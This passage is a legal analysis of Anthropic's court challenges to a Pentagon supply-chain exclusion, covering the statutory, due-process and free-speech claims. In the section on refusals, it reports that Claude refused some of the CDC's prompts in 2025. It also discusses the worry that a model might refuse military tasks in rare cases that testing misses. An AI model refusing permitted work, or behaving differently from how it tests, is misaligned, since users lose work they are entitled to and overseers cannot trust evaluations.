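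There is much less evidence that Anthropic demanded an approval role. Michael later said he was referring to a meeting on December 4, 2025, at which Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two restrictions. Anthropic denies ever asking for an approval role and says it proposed contract language giving up any veto over operations. Even by Michael's account, the call was a way for the Pentagon to use Claude beyond what the contract allowed. Still, an officer would understandably not want to depend on reaching a company executive during an attack.

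Several of Michael's other concerns apply to the whole industry. No developer can fully explain how its models reach their answers, and many leading AI companies employ foreign nationals, which the Pentagon also called a risk. In California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that the only remaining factor specific to Anthropic was the Pentagon's lack of trust in it.

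To explain its distrust of Anthropic, the government later cited an internal message in which Amodei accused the Pentagon and OpenAI, a rival developer, of "safety theater." But the article that published the message is dated March 4, the day after Hegseth made his determination. Lin found no evidence that the Pentagon knew of the message when it acted.

### The refusals and the Maduro operation

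The majority also relied on Claude's record in government. It wrote that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked.

The only such incident Lin described took place in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. The agency was using the commercial model, which had stricter limits than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. Lin saw no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result or suspected bad faith.

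The incident proves that Claude's restrictions can interfere with legitimate government work even when nobody intends them to, but not that Claude Gov would fail soldiers. Anthropic said it had received only positive feedback from government customers about Claude's performance, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no case in which the usage restrictions had obstructed a military operation.

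In the other episode, an Anthropic executive, whom the government has not named, commented to a Pentagon contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael wrote that the comment raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the opinion, press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identify the contractor as Palantir, which sells data analysis software to the military, and the operation as the January 3 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

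Nobody has established what the executive asked. Lin could not tell from the evidence whether the concern was that Claude might not be capable enough for the task, that the operation was illegal or immoral, or something else. Michael did not point to anything Anthropic had done to stop the use of Claude. Before the exclusion, Amodei had assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

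The majority described the episode as a dispute over whether the contract barred the use, which left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed. But Michael wrote in his memorandum that the contract "clearly permitted" the use, which fits that description poorly. By his account, the Pentagon was confident of its rights but worried about what Anthropic might do anyway.

That worry was understandable, since a military that hears a supplier asking questions about a secret raid will wonder how the supplier will react to the next one. But such questions could lead to a shutdown only if Anthropic had some way to shut Claude down. The government's lawyer nevertheless told Lin in March that "questioning" the technology's use was a sign of subversive tendencies. In her first decision in the case, which *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* quotes, Lin found nothing in section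 3252 to support that "Orwellian notion."

### From the kill switch to the next version

Anthropic's main reply to Michael was that it has no back door or remote "kill switch," and that nobody at the company can log in to a Pentagon system to change or disable a running model. An installed model also does not learn from use or get worse with time, so it cannot drift. To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, and the Pentagon has to install it in place of the old one. Thiyagu Ramasamy, testifying for Anthropic, swore that the government had fundamentally misunderstood how classified systems use Claude, according to *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*.

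By the time of Lin's August ruling, the government had largely dropped the claim that Anthropic could tamper with installed models. According to Lawfare, the government's concern at the final hearing in California was "undisclosed guardrails," restrictions that Anthropic might build into Claude to carry out its own moral views and that could endanger troops and civilians.

The D.C. Circuit majority gave a similar answer to the kill switch argument. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." AI models improve so quickly that a military still using last year's version would soon fall behind. To keep up, it would have to install new models from Anthropic repeatedly, and any of them might contain a new restriction.

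This argument is better than Michael's and doesn't depend on anyone being hostile, but it describes a milder danger. Under Michael's theory, someone at Anthropic might deliberately make Claude stop working in the middle of a battle. If the problem is in the next version, though, the Pentagon has a chance to catch it first, because cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. If the new model refuses too much, the Pentagon can keep the old one while it looks for another supplier.

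The government's argument therefore depends on the restriction being undisclosed, because one found in testing would be an inconvenience, but one that testing missed could get people killed. Lin noted that the Pentagon's evidence did not explain why its tests would miss hidden biases. One plausible reason is that testers cannot try every situation, and a model might refuse only in rare circumstances that nobody thought to simulate. But the same is true of any replacement for Claude, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier as a technology. Anthropic stands out because it told the Pentagon there were military tasks it did not want Claude to do. That could make a hidden refusal more likely, or less likely because the company is open about its limits. The technical evidence does little to settle this question, which depends on a judgment about the company's character.

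### The argument from accountability

The America First Policy Institute makes a different argument in its brief supporting the government, that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the American people. Todd Blanche made the same argument in the April post that Fox News quoted. He wrote that operational control belongs to the commander in chief and the Pentagon, and that the military "needs full access" to any Anthropic model built into its sensitive systems.

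The argument does not depend on whether the two restrictions are wise. If Congress bans lethal autonomous weapons, voters can punish or reward its members and a later Congress can change the law, but the public has no such control over a ban Anthropic imposes through its contracts and training. Another company with worse judgment could use the same power to keep its software out of a war that most Americans support. A promise never to interfere would not fully solve the problem, because a commander planning an operation has to consider what a supplier could do as well as what it says it will do. The more tasks the military hands to AI models, the more a few companies' training decisions would shape how it fights.

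The think tank's argument is a strong reason for the Pentagon not to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. Anthropic agrees that the Pentagon may refuse to buy it. Amodei wrote in February that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions." The argument does less to explain why the Pentagon needed section 4713, because an official who declines to buy a product has already kept control of military decisions. The exclusion adds to that control only where Claude reaches the military through another company or where the Pentagon cannot replace Claude quickly.

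### Officials who kept seeking Anthropic's models

Other parts of the government soon treated Anthropic as a partner. On April 7, five weeks after the exclusion, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, an effort to use its new Mythos model to defend software against cyberattacks. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies beforehand, and it later gave government partners access to the model. On April 17, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos, and Anthropic described the talks as productive.

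Lin also cited news reports at the time that the White House budget office was preparing rules to let agencies use Mythos, and that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, is part of the Pentagon. If the reports were right, part of the department was deploying a new Anthropic model while the rest was removing the old ones. The government gave Lin no evidence explaining why it would work so closely with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

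One possible explanation is that an agency looking for weaknesses in software can check the results before acting on them, and a refusal only delays its work, whereas a refusal in combat could get people killed. Other officials may also have disagreed with Hegseth, or thought the product was good enough to use despite the risk. These explanations are compatible with the majority's view that Claude might refuse some tasks. They are much harder to reconcile with Michael's claim that Anthropic was a hostile party with the motive to plant vulnerabilities, since an agency that believed this would be very unlikely to let the company's newest model near its networks.

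### How far judges defer

Under Section 1327, the D.C. Circuit must set aside an exclusion that is "arbitrary" or "capricious" or that lacks substantial support in the agency's record. In the ordinary version of this test, judges ask whether the agency considered the important factors and gave a reasonable explanation that fits the evidence, not whether they would have made the same decision.

Judges are even more cautious when the decision concerns national security, because they lack the military's expertise and a mistake could be disastrous. Anthropic acknowledged this in its brief, but quoted the Supreme Court's warning in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) that deference does not mean "abdication of the judicial role." The government won that case. The Court upheld a ban that covered even training terrorist groups in peaceful methods, and accepted the government's prediction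 that such help would free the groups' resources for violence.

*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is a more helpful precedent for Anthropic. In that case, the Supreme Court rejected the commerce secretary's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence did not match it. Anthropic argues that the Pentagon's explanation fails in the same way, since the department kept negotiating with a supposed saboteur and planned to keep using Anthropic's software for up to six months. But the census case did not involve military risk, and a judge could think the "hostile party" label was exaggerated and still find the Pentagon's fear of refusals sincere.

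Deference also matters more for some factual questions than for others. The Pentagon had the least claim to deference on whether Anthropic can log in to a classified network, which engineers can answer and judges can check, and it did badly on that question. The majority decided the case largely on a prediction about whether a future model might refuse an order, and on how much of that risk an army should accept. Anthropic had admitted that it trains restrictions into Claude, so the majority needed only to find that the Pentagon's worry about them was reasonable. It concluded that weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility and that he "did not transgress any limits on his authority," as quoted in a summary of the D.C. Circuit case.

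Lin reached the opposite result on much the same evidence. She applied the narrower definition in section 3252, and in her ruling the absence of a kill switch and the continued negotiations counted heavily against the Pentagon. Those facts mattered far less to the majority in Washington, which asked only what Anthropic's restrictions might prevent Claude from doing.

### Whether the Pentagon could have done something milder

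Besides finding a risk, Section 4713 required Hegseth to determine that "less intrusive measures" were not reasonably available. That determination is probably the weakest part of the Pentagon's case. Lin found that neither Michael's memorandum nor anything else in the record before her discussed which milder measures the department had considered, and Hegseth's letters to Congress didn't either.

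The simplest alternative was to stop buying Claude. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the panel in May that the government could do that if the model did not meet its needs, Bloomberg Government reported. *D.C. Circuit Review*, the legal blog Notice & Comment's weekly summary of the court, drew a similar contrast between simply winding down the relationship and the government's public break with Anthropic.

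Declining to renew the contract would have dealt with the Pentagon's direct purchases by ending the $200 million agreement, which the Pentagon canceled anyway, and keeping Claude off GenAI.mil. That would not have been enough on its own, because much of the military's use of Claude came through other companies. Contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the government, so a commander could still have found it in their software. Some contractors had also used Claude to make products that did not contain it.

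The Pentagon had other ways to address that problem. In its brief, Anthropic listed ordinary procurement rules that allow an agency to end a contract for its own convenience, order changes to the work or negotiate a subcontractor's removal. The Pentagon could have combined these with a standard clause forbidding Claude in any system that troops rely on in operations. Anthropic also suggested limiting the ban to systems that might plausibly involve autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

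The majority defended a clean break by arguing that checking every contractor's uses would be slow and uncertain. That is a fair objection to Anthropic's narrowest proposal, which would require many judgments about which systems might one day involve surveillance, and contractors might get some of them wrong. But it is a poor objection to banning Claude only in delivered systems, since a contractor generally knows what it has put into its own product.

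The exclusion also covers uses that have little to do with the danger the majority described. If a contractor uses Claude to draft a progress report on a Pentagon job and Claude refuses, the contractor can write the report some other way, and no operation depends on Claude's answer. Banning this use might make sense if Anthropic wanted to spy on the report, but the majority did not uphold the exclusion on that basis.

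It is also unclear whether the argument for a clean break came from Hegseth or from the judges. Since *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), judges have generally upheld an agency's decision only on grounds that the agency itself gave, so that officials have to think through a decision before their lawyers defend it. Anthropic says that in March Hegseth only asserted that milder measures were unavailable, without explaining why. The majority could properly rely on the need for a clean break if he explained it when he reconsidered the exclusion in June. Otherwise, the judges supplied a reason that the statute required him to give.

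## Whether Anthropic was owed a hearing before its exclusion

Anthropic had already gone to court when it first saw the Pentagon's supporting evidence, fifteen days after receiving notice of the exclusion. The company argues that this broke two rules. Section 4713 requires an agency to notify a supplier and let it respond before excluding it. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to deprive anyone, including a corporation, of liberty or property "without due process of law," which usually means notice and a hearing first, though the hearing can be an exchange of letters. Section 4713 makes an exception for emergencies, but Congress cannot reduce what the Constitution guarantees. The majority rejected both claims, for different reasons.

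### The notice rule and its emergency exception

Under section 4713(b)(2), an agency considering an exclusion must notify the supplier and share the information behind the proposal, as far as national security allows. The supplier then has 30 days to submit evidence and arguments against it. The agency head makes the written determination only after that.

Section 4713(c) lets the agency head act before notifying the supplier and hearing its response if "an urgent national security interest requires the immediate exercise of the authority." The D.C. Circuit explained that the agency must still do both "as soon as practicable" after dealing with the emergency. It must then promptly consider the response and change its determination if the response justifies it.

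Hegseth relied on this exception. Anthropic complains in its rehearing petition, which Bot Mutiny quotes, that he did so "in a single conclusory sentence." The phrase he used, "an urgent national security interest," comes from the statute, so it doesn't identify the emergency.

Courts generally expect an agency to give reasons, even on security matters. Anthropic's main brief cited *Amerijet International v. Pistole* (2014). In that case, a cargo airline asked the Transportation Security Administration to relax some screening rules, and the D.C. Circuit sent several of the agency's refusals back because they stated conclusions with almost no reasoning. The Pentagon's best answer is that Congress required a written determination that an exclusion is necessary, but on urgency required only that the agency head "determines" that the need exists. An emergency power would also be of little use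 if an official had to write a long memorandum before using it, though Hegseth could have described the emergency in two or three sentences.

The facts make the missing explanation more of a problem. Law & Crime quotes Anthropic's argument that Hegseth's "own actions contradict his claims," because he ordered the military to keep using Claude for up to six months. The ordinary 30-day response period would have fitted easily within that phase-out. The two restrictions had also been in Anthropic's terms from the start.

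The exclusion could have been urgent despite its long phase-out, because removing software from military networks takes time and an early order starts the work sooner. The exclusion also stopped contractors from building Claude into more systems during an active military conflict. This is a reasonable case for halting new installations at once, but a weaker one for imposing the whole exclusion, with no end date, before hearing from Anthropic.

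Ordinary procurement rules separate those two steps. An agency can suspend a contractor immediately and hear its objections afterward, but a suspension is temporary. Debarment, which lasts for a fixed period of years, normally requires notice and a chance to respond first. TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), which several technology industry groups filed in support of Anthropic, argues that the Pentagon effectively debarred the company without the required process.

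### Harmless error

The majority answered the statutory claim by holding that any error was harmless, not by relying on Hegseth's sentence about urgency. Courts call an error harmless when it made no difference to the result, and they usually let the result stand. In *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), the Supreme Court held that whoever challenges an agency's decision normally has to show that the error harmed them.

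The majority found that the Pentagon had made up for the missing hearing. After its March 4 notice, the Pentagon sent a supplemental one on March 19 with supporting materials, including the Michael memorandum. Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused on June 3 to change his decision. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as writing that because Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge," it "can no longer show prejudice" from not having had a hearing earlier.

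Most of this happened while the case was in court. According to the D.C. Circuit's docket, the government filed its opposition to Anthropic's request for a stay on March 19, the same day it sent the materials. Hegseth refused reconsideration two weeks after oral argument and one day before both sides' supplemental briefs were due. The judges had ordered those briefs on their own initiative. Anthropic told the court about the refusal on the evening of June 4, after the briefs had been filed.

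If the refusal counted as a new exclusion, a petition challenging only the March decision might not cover it, and the 60-day deadline for challenging it had begun to run. Anthropic therefore filed its second petition, No. 26-1162, which Foretek reported on June 18. When the panel joined the two cases, it ordered another round of briefs, which ran until August 3. Henderson would have refused the extra briefing.

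In that round, Anthropic argued that the June decision did not fix the original one, according to MLex's *Anthropic says DOD 'decision' can't substitute for pre-decisional process*. The government had argued that any error in the "timing or sequencing" of the process was harmless.

A good practical argument supports the government. If the court set aside the March decision because Anthropic had no chance to respond, Hegseth could read the response he already has and exclude the company again. Congress also accepted in section 4713(c) that a hearing after the decision can sometimes be enough. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), the Supreme Court was similarly lenient toward rules that agencies had issued without advance notice and then finalized after collecting comments, and it declined to ask whether the agencies had kept an open mind in between.

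But for the March decision, the relevant question is whether a hearing *before* March 3 might have changed it, not what a new hearing would achieve now. Hegseth's refusal in June is poor evidence of what an earlier hearing would have done. By June he had been defending the exclusion in two courts for nearly three months. He had announced the designation on social media on February 27, saying "This decision is final," and had linked it to an order from President Trump. Reversing it would have meant admitting a public mistake and departing from that order.

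The D.C. Circuit recognized this problem in *National Tour Brokers Association v. United States* (1978), which Anthropic cites. The court doubted that comments submitted after an agency had adopted a rule could replace comments submitted earlier, since people become more defensive once they have made a final decision.

There is also some evidence that a hearing would have mattered. Once Anthropic had answered the claim that it could alter Claude in use, the government fell back on the argument about future versions. If Anthropic had been able to respond in February, Hegseth would have had to decide without the most alarming part of the case against it. He might have excluded Claude anyway, since he had threatened on February 24 to do so over the contract terms alone. Even then, he might have chosen a narrower measure, such as a ban that let contractors use Claude for their own paperwork.

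The majority's approach could also weaken the notice rule in later cases. An agency that wrongly claimed an emergency could exclude a supplier, invite its objections, reject them and then tell the court that the supplier had lost nothing, even though the supplier had lost business that it could not recover from the government. Anthropic was excluded for 91 days between the notice and the June refusal. A court could limit the damage by requiring the agency to show that it had genuinely reconsidered, but the majority's statement that a failed challenge removes the prejudice does not clearly require this.

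### What earlier cases required

A company bringing a due process claim must first show that the government took away something the Constitution protects. Nobody has a right to a government contract, but the D.C. Circuit does protect companies from public stigma combined with a change in legal status, a rule lawyers call "stigma-plus." The rule goes back to *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), in which a police chief posted notices in liquor stores forbidding sales to a named woman. The Supreme Court held that the chief owed her notice and a hearing first, because the posting both disgraced her and took away a right that other residents had.

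The D.C. Circuit applied that rule to a Pentagon blacklist on August 18, 2026, five weeks before it ruled against Anthropic. Garcia (2026), writing for a unanimous panel of three other judges, found in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* that a Chinese sensor maker had a protected interest because the Pentagon had publicly listed it as a "Chinese military company" and the listing made it ineligible for certain government contracts. Hesai did not have to name a contract it had lost, because losing the right to compete was enough. By that reasoning, Anthropic also has a protected interest, since the Pentagon labeled it a security risk and barred it from the department's contracts.

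The next issue is what process the government must provide, and when. In all the main D.C. Circuit cases that support Anthropic's side, the court faulted the government for not giving the affected party a chance to answer the evidence before the decision became final.

| Case | What the government did | What the court required |
|---|---|---|
| *Old Dominion Dairy Products* (1980) | Denied contracts to a military dairy supplier after concluding, without telling it, that it lacked integrity | Notice of the charges and a chance to answer before the government acts on them |
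| *National Council of Resistance of Iran* (2001) | Designated two organizations together as a foreign terrorist organization | Notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply in writing before the designation, unless the government shows a "particularized need" to wait |
| *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran* (2010) | Refused to take a group off the terrorism list, and showed it the unclassified record only afterward | A chance to rebut that record before the decision becomes final |
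| *Ralls* (2014) | Prohibited a company's purchase of four other companies on national security grounds | Access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it |
| *Hesai* (2026) | Relisted a company as a Chinese military company on new evidence | The unclassified material and a chance to respond before the listing becomes final |

Anthropic draws on these cases in its rehearing petition to argue that the ruling gives an American company "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations." The comparison is accurate about timing, but after the decision Anthropic did get the Pentagon's materials and a chance to answer them.

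The government can sometimes act before holding a hearing. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing* (1974), the Supreme Court allowed officials to seize a yacht without warning because the owner could otherwise have sailed it away. In *Palestine Information Office v. Shultz* (1988), the D.C. Circuit cited the need for prompt action in a volatile diplomatic situation when it allowed the State Department to close a foreign mission without an advance hearing. In both cases, waiting for a hearing could have defeated the government's purpose.

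Garcia treated these as exceptions that the government must justify with specifics, and rejected the argument that national security alone is enough to postpone a hearing. The Pentagon had suggested that companies warned in advance might hide their ties to foreign governments, but it had not explained how Hesai would do so, as a publicly traded company that already knew the Pentagon was considering it.

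The panel in *Hesai* also took a much stricter view of harmless error. It refused to presume that a response from Hesai would have been useless, even though the Pentagon objected that the company had not said what new evidence it would have offered. Garcia, quoting an earlier case, wrote that courts should not excuse an agency's complete failure to follow a required procedure if there is "any uncertainty at all" about the effect. The day after the decision, Anthropic sent the panel in its own case a letter attaching a new ruling, almost certainly *Hesai*. The government replied a week later.

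### Whether Anthropic's case is different

The majority held that the need to move quickly allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic first and hear from it afterward. It thought the Pentagon had notified the company "promptly" and then given it a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion. Under the earlier cases, the hearing can come afterward only if the need for speed was specific and real. The majority avoided the question of urgency on the statutory claim by finding the error harmless, but its reasoning on the constitutional claim depends on the urgency being real.

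The strongest argument for treating this case differently from the precedents is that Claude was already inside military systems. A model that refused an order during a war might threaten an operation, while Hesai's presence on a list for another month did not. In the 2001 terrorism case, the court said the harm from giving notice was "not immediately apparent," which implies that judges may accept an emergency that is apparent from the circumstances even if the official explained it badly. A military conflict is such a circumstance, and judges are reluctant to tell a defense secretary in wartime that he had time to wait.

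It is hard to see why the conflict would justify denying Anthropic a hearing. The company's reply to a draft notice would not have made Claude more likely to refuse an order, and commanders were going to keep using the model for months anyway. Advance notice also could not have tipped the company off, as it might tip off a yacht owner facing seizure, because Hegseth had threatened Amodei with the designation in person a week earlier.

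This threat and the months of negotiation gave Anthropic notice that a designation was possible, and the company had argued at length for its two restrictions. But it could not rebut the claims about backdoors and midbattle shutdowns because nobody had raised them with the company. According to the undisputed account of the February 24 meeting, Hegseth said nothing about Claude being unsafe, insecure or open to compromise.

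Congress also wrote an emergency exception into section 4713, whereas the law behind the Chinese military list did not mention advance notice. The exception shows that Congress thought some exclusions could not wait, but not that Anthropic's was one of them. The Supreme Court also held in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985) that the Constitution, not the statute, sets the minimum procedure once a protected interest is at stake.

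Anthropic has a weaker claim than Hesai or the Iranian group that it was denied a hearing, because in the spring it saw the materials, answered them and got a decision. Hesai could not answer the new evidence before the Pentagon relisted the company, and the Iranian group could submit material but could not see what it was supposed to rebut. But the precedents favor Anthropic on whether it was heard in time, and a panel of the D.C. Circuit has to follow them unless the full court overrules them.

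But winning this claim might not lift the exclusion. In *Hesai* and both terrorism cases, the court left the designation in force and told the government to provide the missing process. If the full court did the same for Anthropic, the Pentagon could point out that it has already held the hearing. To win anything further, Anthropic would have to persuade the judges that the June review was inadequate or that the March decision should not stay in force in the meantime.

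### The opposite ruling in California

On August 27, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had denied Anthropic the process the Fifth Amendment requires before a deprivation. She found that Anthropic had a protected liberty interest, that skipping a prior hearing created a serious risk of error, and that the government had shown no urgency to justify skipping it. She ruled after Hegseth's June refusal, so both she and the D.C. Circuit majority reviewed a completed process.

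The courts disagree partly because they reviewed different government actions. Lin reviewed the two social media directives of February 27 as well as the section 3252 designation. The directives threatened far more of Anthropic's business than the section 4713 exclusion does, which strengthens the case for hearing the company first. Neither post offered Anthropic a way to respond.

The two statutes also require different procedures. Section 3252 does not require notice to the supplier, and Lin suggested that Congress left out a notice requirement because it expected most targets to be foreign adversaries without due process rights. Section 3252 instead requires other safeguards, including consultation with procurement officials and an explanation to Congress, and Pentagon regulations add a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that it made procedural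 errors in the section 3252 designation, and Lin found that they were not harmless. Her finding therefore does little to show whether the Pentagon's lapse under section 4713 was harmless.

The differences matter less on the question of urgency. Hegseth made both designations on the same day and largely on the same paperwork. The letter about section 3252 took effect immediately and gave Anthropic 30 days to appeal. The Pentagon withheld the supporting documents until after the company sued. If a military emergency made a prior hearing impossible under one statute, it presumably did so under the other. Lin and the D.C. Circuit majority disagreed about whether the Pentagon had shown such an emergency.

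## Whether the exclusion punished Anthropic's speech

The First Amendment forbids the government to punish a person or company for speaking, even by withholding something it had no duty to give. Anthropic argues that Hegseth broke this rule by excluding it over its public stand on AI safety. To win such a claim, which lawyers call First Amendment retaliation, a company must prove three things:

1. It engaged in speech that the First Amendment protects.
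2. The government took materially adverse action against it, meaning action that did it real harm.
3. The speech caused the action.

Katsas and Rao accepted the first two, writing in an extract of their opinion published by Reason that the First Amendment "squarely protects" Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that the exclusion "plainly qualifies" as materially adverse. In April the panel had seen no proof that the exclusion was keeping Anthropic quiet, but the two positions are compatible because, under the precedent Anthropic cited, judges consider whether the government's action would deter a speaker of "ordinary firmness." A company that keeps speaking despite such action can therefore still have a claim.

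Free speech groups with quite different politics backed Anthropic. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in California, had the support of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the libertarian Cato Institute. The same coalition filed in the D.C. Circuit. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion* (2026) asked that court to accept a brief from two civil liberties organizations, and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) also filed a brief there supporting Anthropic. In California, 38 employees of AI companies warned that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" about the technology. But the majority did not dispute that kind of harm. Anthropic lost on the third element, cause, and outsiders have no special knowledge of why Hegseth acted.

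### The argument from timing

The majority relied mostly on the timing of events. Anthropic has campaigned for AI safety since its founding and calls it "the core of Anthropic's mission." The Pentagon did nothing to punish the company for this throughout 2024 and 2025, and gave it a major contract in July 2025. In January 2026, Amodei published a long essay calling for "limits" and "safeguards" on AI-powered weapons in democracies, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. Hegseth announced the exclusion only on February 27, the day after Amodei gave his final refusal of the all-lawful-uses term. Katsas concluded that "the nub of this dispute was contractual."

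The ultimatum of February 24 may be the best evidence for this view. Two days before Amodei's public statement of February 26, Hegseth had named the penalty and said Anthropic could avoid it by accepting the term. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the Supreme Court held that an employer does not show a retaliatory motive merely by going ahead with a step it was considering before it learned of an employee's complaint. By the same logic, Amodei's statement cannot have caused a threat that Hegseth had already made.

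Anthropic's earlier publicity could still have provoked the threat. News reports in January and February had described the dispute, and Amodei had discussed AI in weapons and surveillance with the *New York Times* on February 12. An official might also tolerate an essay about democracies in general but resent a supplier for taking their dispute to the newspapers.

Another weakness of the timing argument is that Anthropic had been declining the all-lawful-uses term since the fall, and the Pentagon had not excluded it for that either. If the months of delay prove that the speech was not the cause, they are also evidence that the refusal was not. The majority can answer that Hegseth waited because the refusal became final only on February 26. But Amodei rejected the term and criticized the Pentagon's demand in the same public statement that day, so the date alone cannot show which one led to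 the exclusion.

### What Trump, Hegseth and Michael wrote

Anthropic relies on the officials' own words. In his post on February 27, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" run by "Leftwing nut jobs" who had tried to "STRONG-ARM" the Pentagon. He also complained about the contract, accusing the company of trying to make the military obey Anthropic's terms of service instead of the Constitution.

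Hegseth mixed the same two complaints in one post. He accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and of "corporate virtue-signaling that places Silicon Valley ideology above American lives." He mocked its "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "defective altruism," a play on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with long ties to AI safety research. He also demanded access to Claude for every lawful purpose and accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations.

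The majority wrote that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether an executive action is lawful and that, in any case, the post "squarely addresses" the contract. The judges had signaled this approach in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes a question from the bench that began, "Forget about all the crazy rhetoric."

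In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court discounted Trump's hostile statements about Muslims and upheld restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries because the order had a plausible security rationale. Many of those statements came from Trump's election campaign, long before the order, whereas Hegseth insulted Anthropic in the same post in which he directed the Pentagon to designate it a supply chain risk. Anthropic compares this with *Jenner & Block v. Department of Justice* (2025), in which a Washington trial judge found that the text of an executive order against a law firm left no doubt that the firm was being punished for protected activity.

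Michael's memorandum is harder to dismiss as bluster, because officials relied on it in recommending the exclusion. He wrote that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon and cited public statements by its chief executive. He accused the company of using the negotiations for its public relations and of acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." In the part of the opinion that Reason reprints, the majority responds to Hegseth's post but not to these passages.

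The memorandum is difficult to square with the majority's statement that it could "discern no causal connection." According to Bot Mutiny, this is also the main point of Anthropic's free speech argument in the rehearing petition. A defender of the exclusion could say that Michael treated the press campaign as evidence of how Anthropic would behave as a supplier, not as an offense in itself. A military may reasonably worry about a contractor that argues with it in public during secret operations. But even on that account, Anthropic's statements were part of the reason for the exclusion, though they may not have been decisive.

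### The opposite finding in California

In her preliminary ruling of March 26, Lin wrote that if the Pentagon had objected only to the contract terms, it "would presumably have just stopped using Claude." Her final judgment of August 27 went further, holding on undisputed facts that the government had retaliated against Anthropic. She called the officials' references to Anthropic's public stance "direct evidence" of their motive.

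In the August judgment, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California based much of this conclusion on how the government acted. Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment on social media before the Pentagon had begun making the formal findings that a designation requires. Lin thought this made little sense except as an attempt to make a public example of Anthropic. She also read the two men's use of "strong-arm" as a complaint about public pressure, because Amodei's private emails had been respectful and he had offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. That reading is plausible, but both men also used the word in connection with Anthropic's terms, and an official could feel strong-armed by a supplier that politely refuses to give way.

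Both courts had the posts and Michael's memorandum before them. They differed in the government actions they reviewed and in how they approached causation.

| | D.C. Circuit majority | Judge Lin |
|---|---|---|
| Action under review | The section 4713 exclusion | The section 3252 designation and the two directives of February 27 |
| Business affected | Pentagon contracts and subcontracts | All federal agencies, and any dealings between Anthropic and military contractors |
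| Use of Hegseth's post | Evidence of motive | Evidence of motive, and itself one of the challenged actions |
| Approach to causation | Anthropic had to prove that its speech caused the exclusion | Anthropic had to prove that speech was a "substantial motivating factor"; the government then had to prove it would have acted anyway |
| Finding | The refused contract term was the cause | Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial cause |

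The breadth of the February 27 directives made Lin's finding easier to reach. Stopping a housing regulator from using Claude does not help troops in combat, and a ban on all business with military contractors would also cover companies' private work. When officials go far beyond what their stated reason requires, a judge may suspect another reason. The section 4713 exclusion is narrower, so it gives less cause for suspicion, although it still goes further than declining to buy Claude.

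A judge could therefore find that the directives were retaliatory but the exclusion was not. However, Hegseth ordered the designation in one of those directives, and the formal determinations followed within days and relied on the same memorandum. A court that took this view would have to explain how the motive changed between Friday and the following Tuesday.

Lin also had to address *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), in which the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind her, rejected a retaliation claim over an executive order with a national security purpose. The evidence of hostility in that case was in talking points issued with the order. Lin distinguished the case because the hostile language about Anthropic appeared in the challenged actions themselves. The D.C. Circuit majority might have found the decision useful because, like the Ninth Circuit, it thought the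 government had a real security reason and had added some insults.

### What would have happened to a silent company

The government answered the retaliation claim by arguing to Lin that the Pentagon "still would have assessed the same risk" if Anthropic had refused the term "without making any public statements."

Officials often have more than one motive. The leading case on this is *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), about a teacher who lost his job after calling a radio station about a school memo. He had also made obscene gestures at students. The Supreme Court did not want his call to protect him from a dismissal he would have faced anyway. It held that once an employee shows that speech was a motivating factor, the employer can still win by proving that it would have made the same decision without the speech. Proving that it *could* have done so is not enough, as Lin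 noted, quoting a later Ninth Circuit case.

Several facts suggest that Anthropic would have fared no better if it had kept its views to itself. Hegseth's January 9 memorandum required an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, whether or not the supplier had criticized anyone. His February 24 ultimatum was about that clause and specifically threatened the designation. The majority also identified a risk that Claude might refuse a military task, and that risk would be the same if Anthropic had stayed silent.

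Other facts support Lin. Anthropic's terms had included the restrictions throughout its two years of work with defense and intelligence agencies, and the Pentagon's records did not mention a supply chain risk until the dispute had become public. Michael wrote that the risk had grown in stages. If the refusal had been enough on its own, he would hardly have needed to cite the later stages, including the one about the press.

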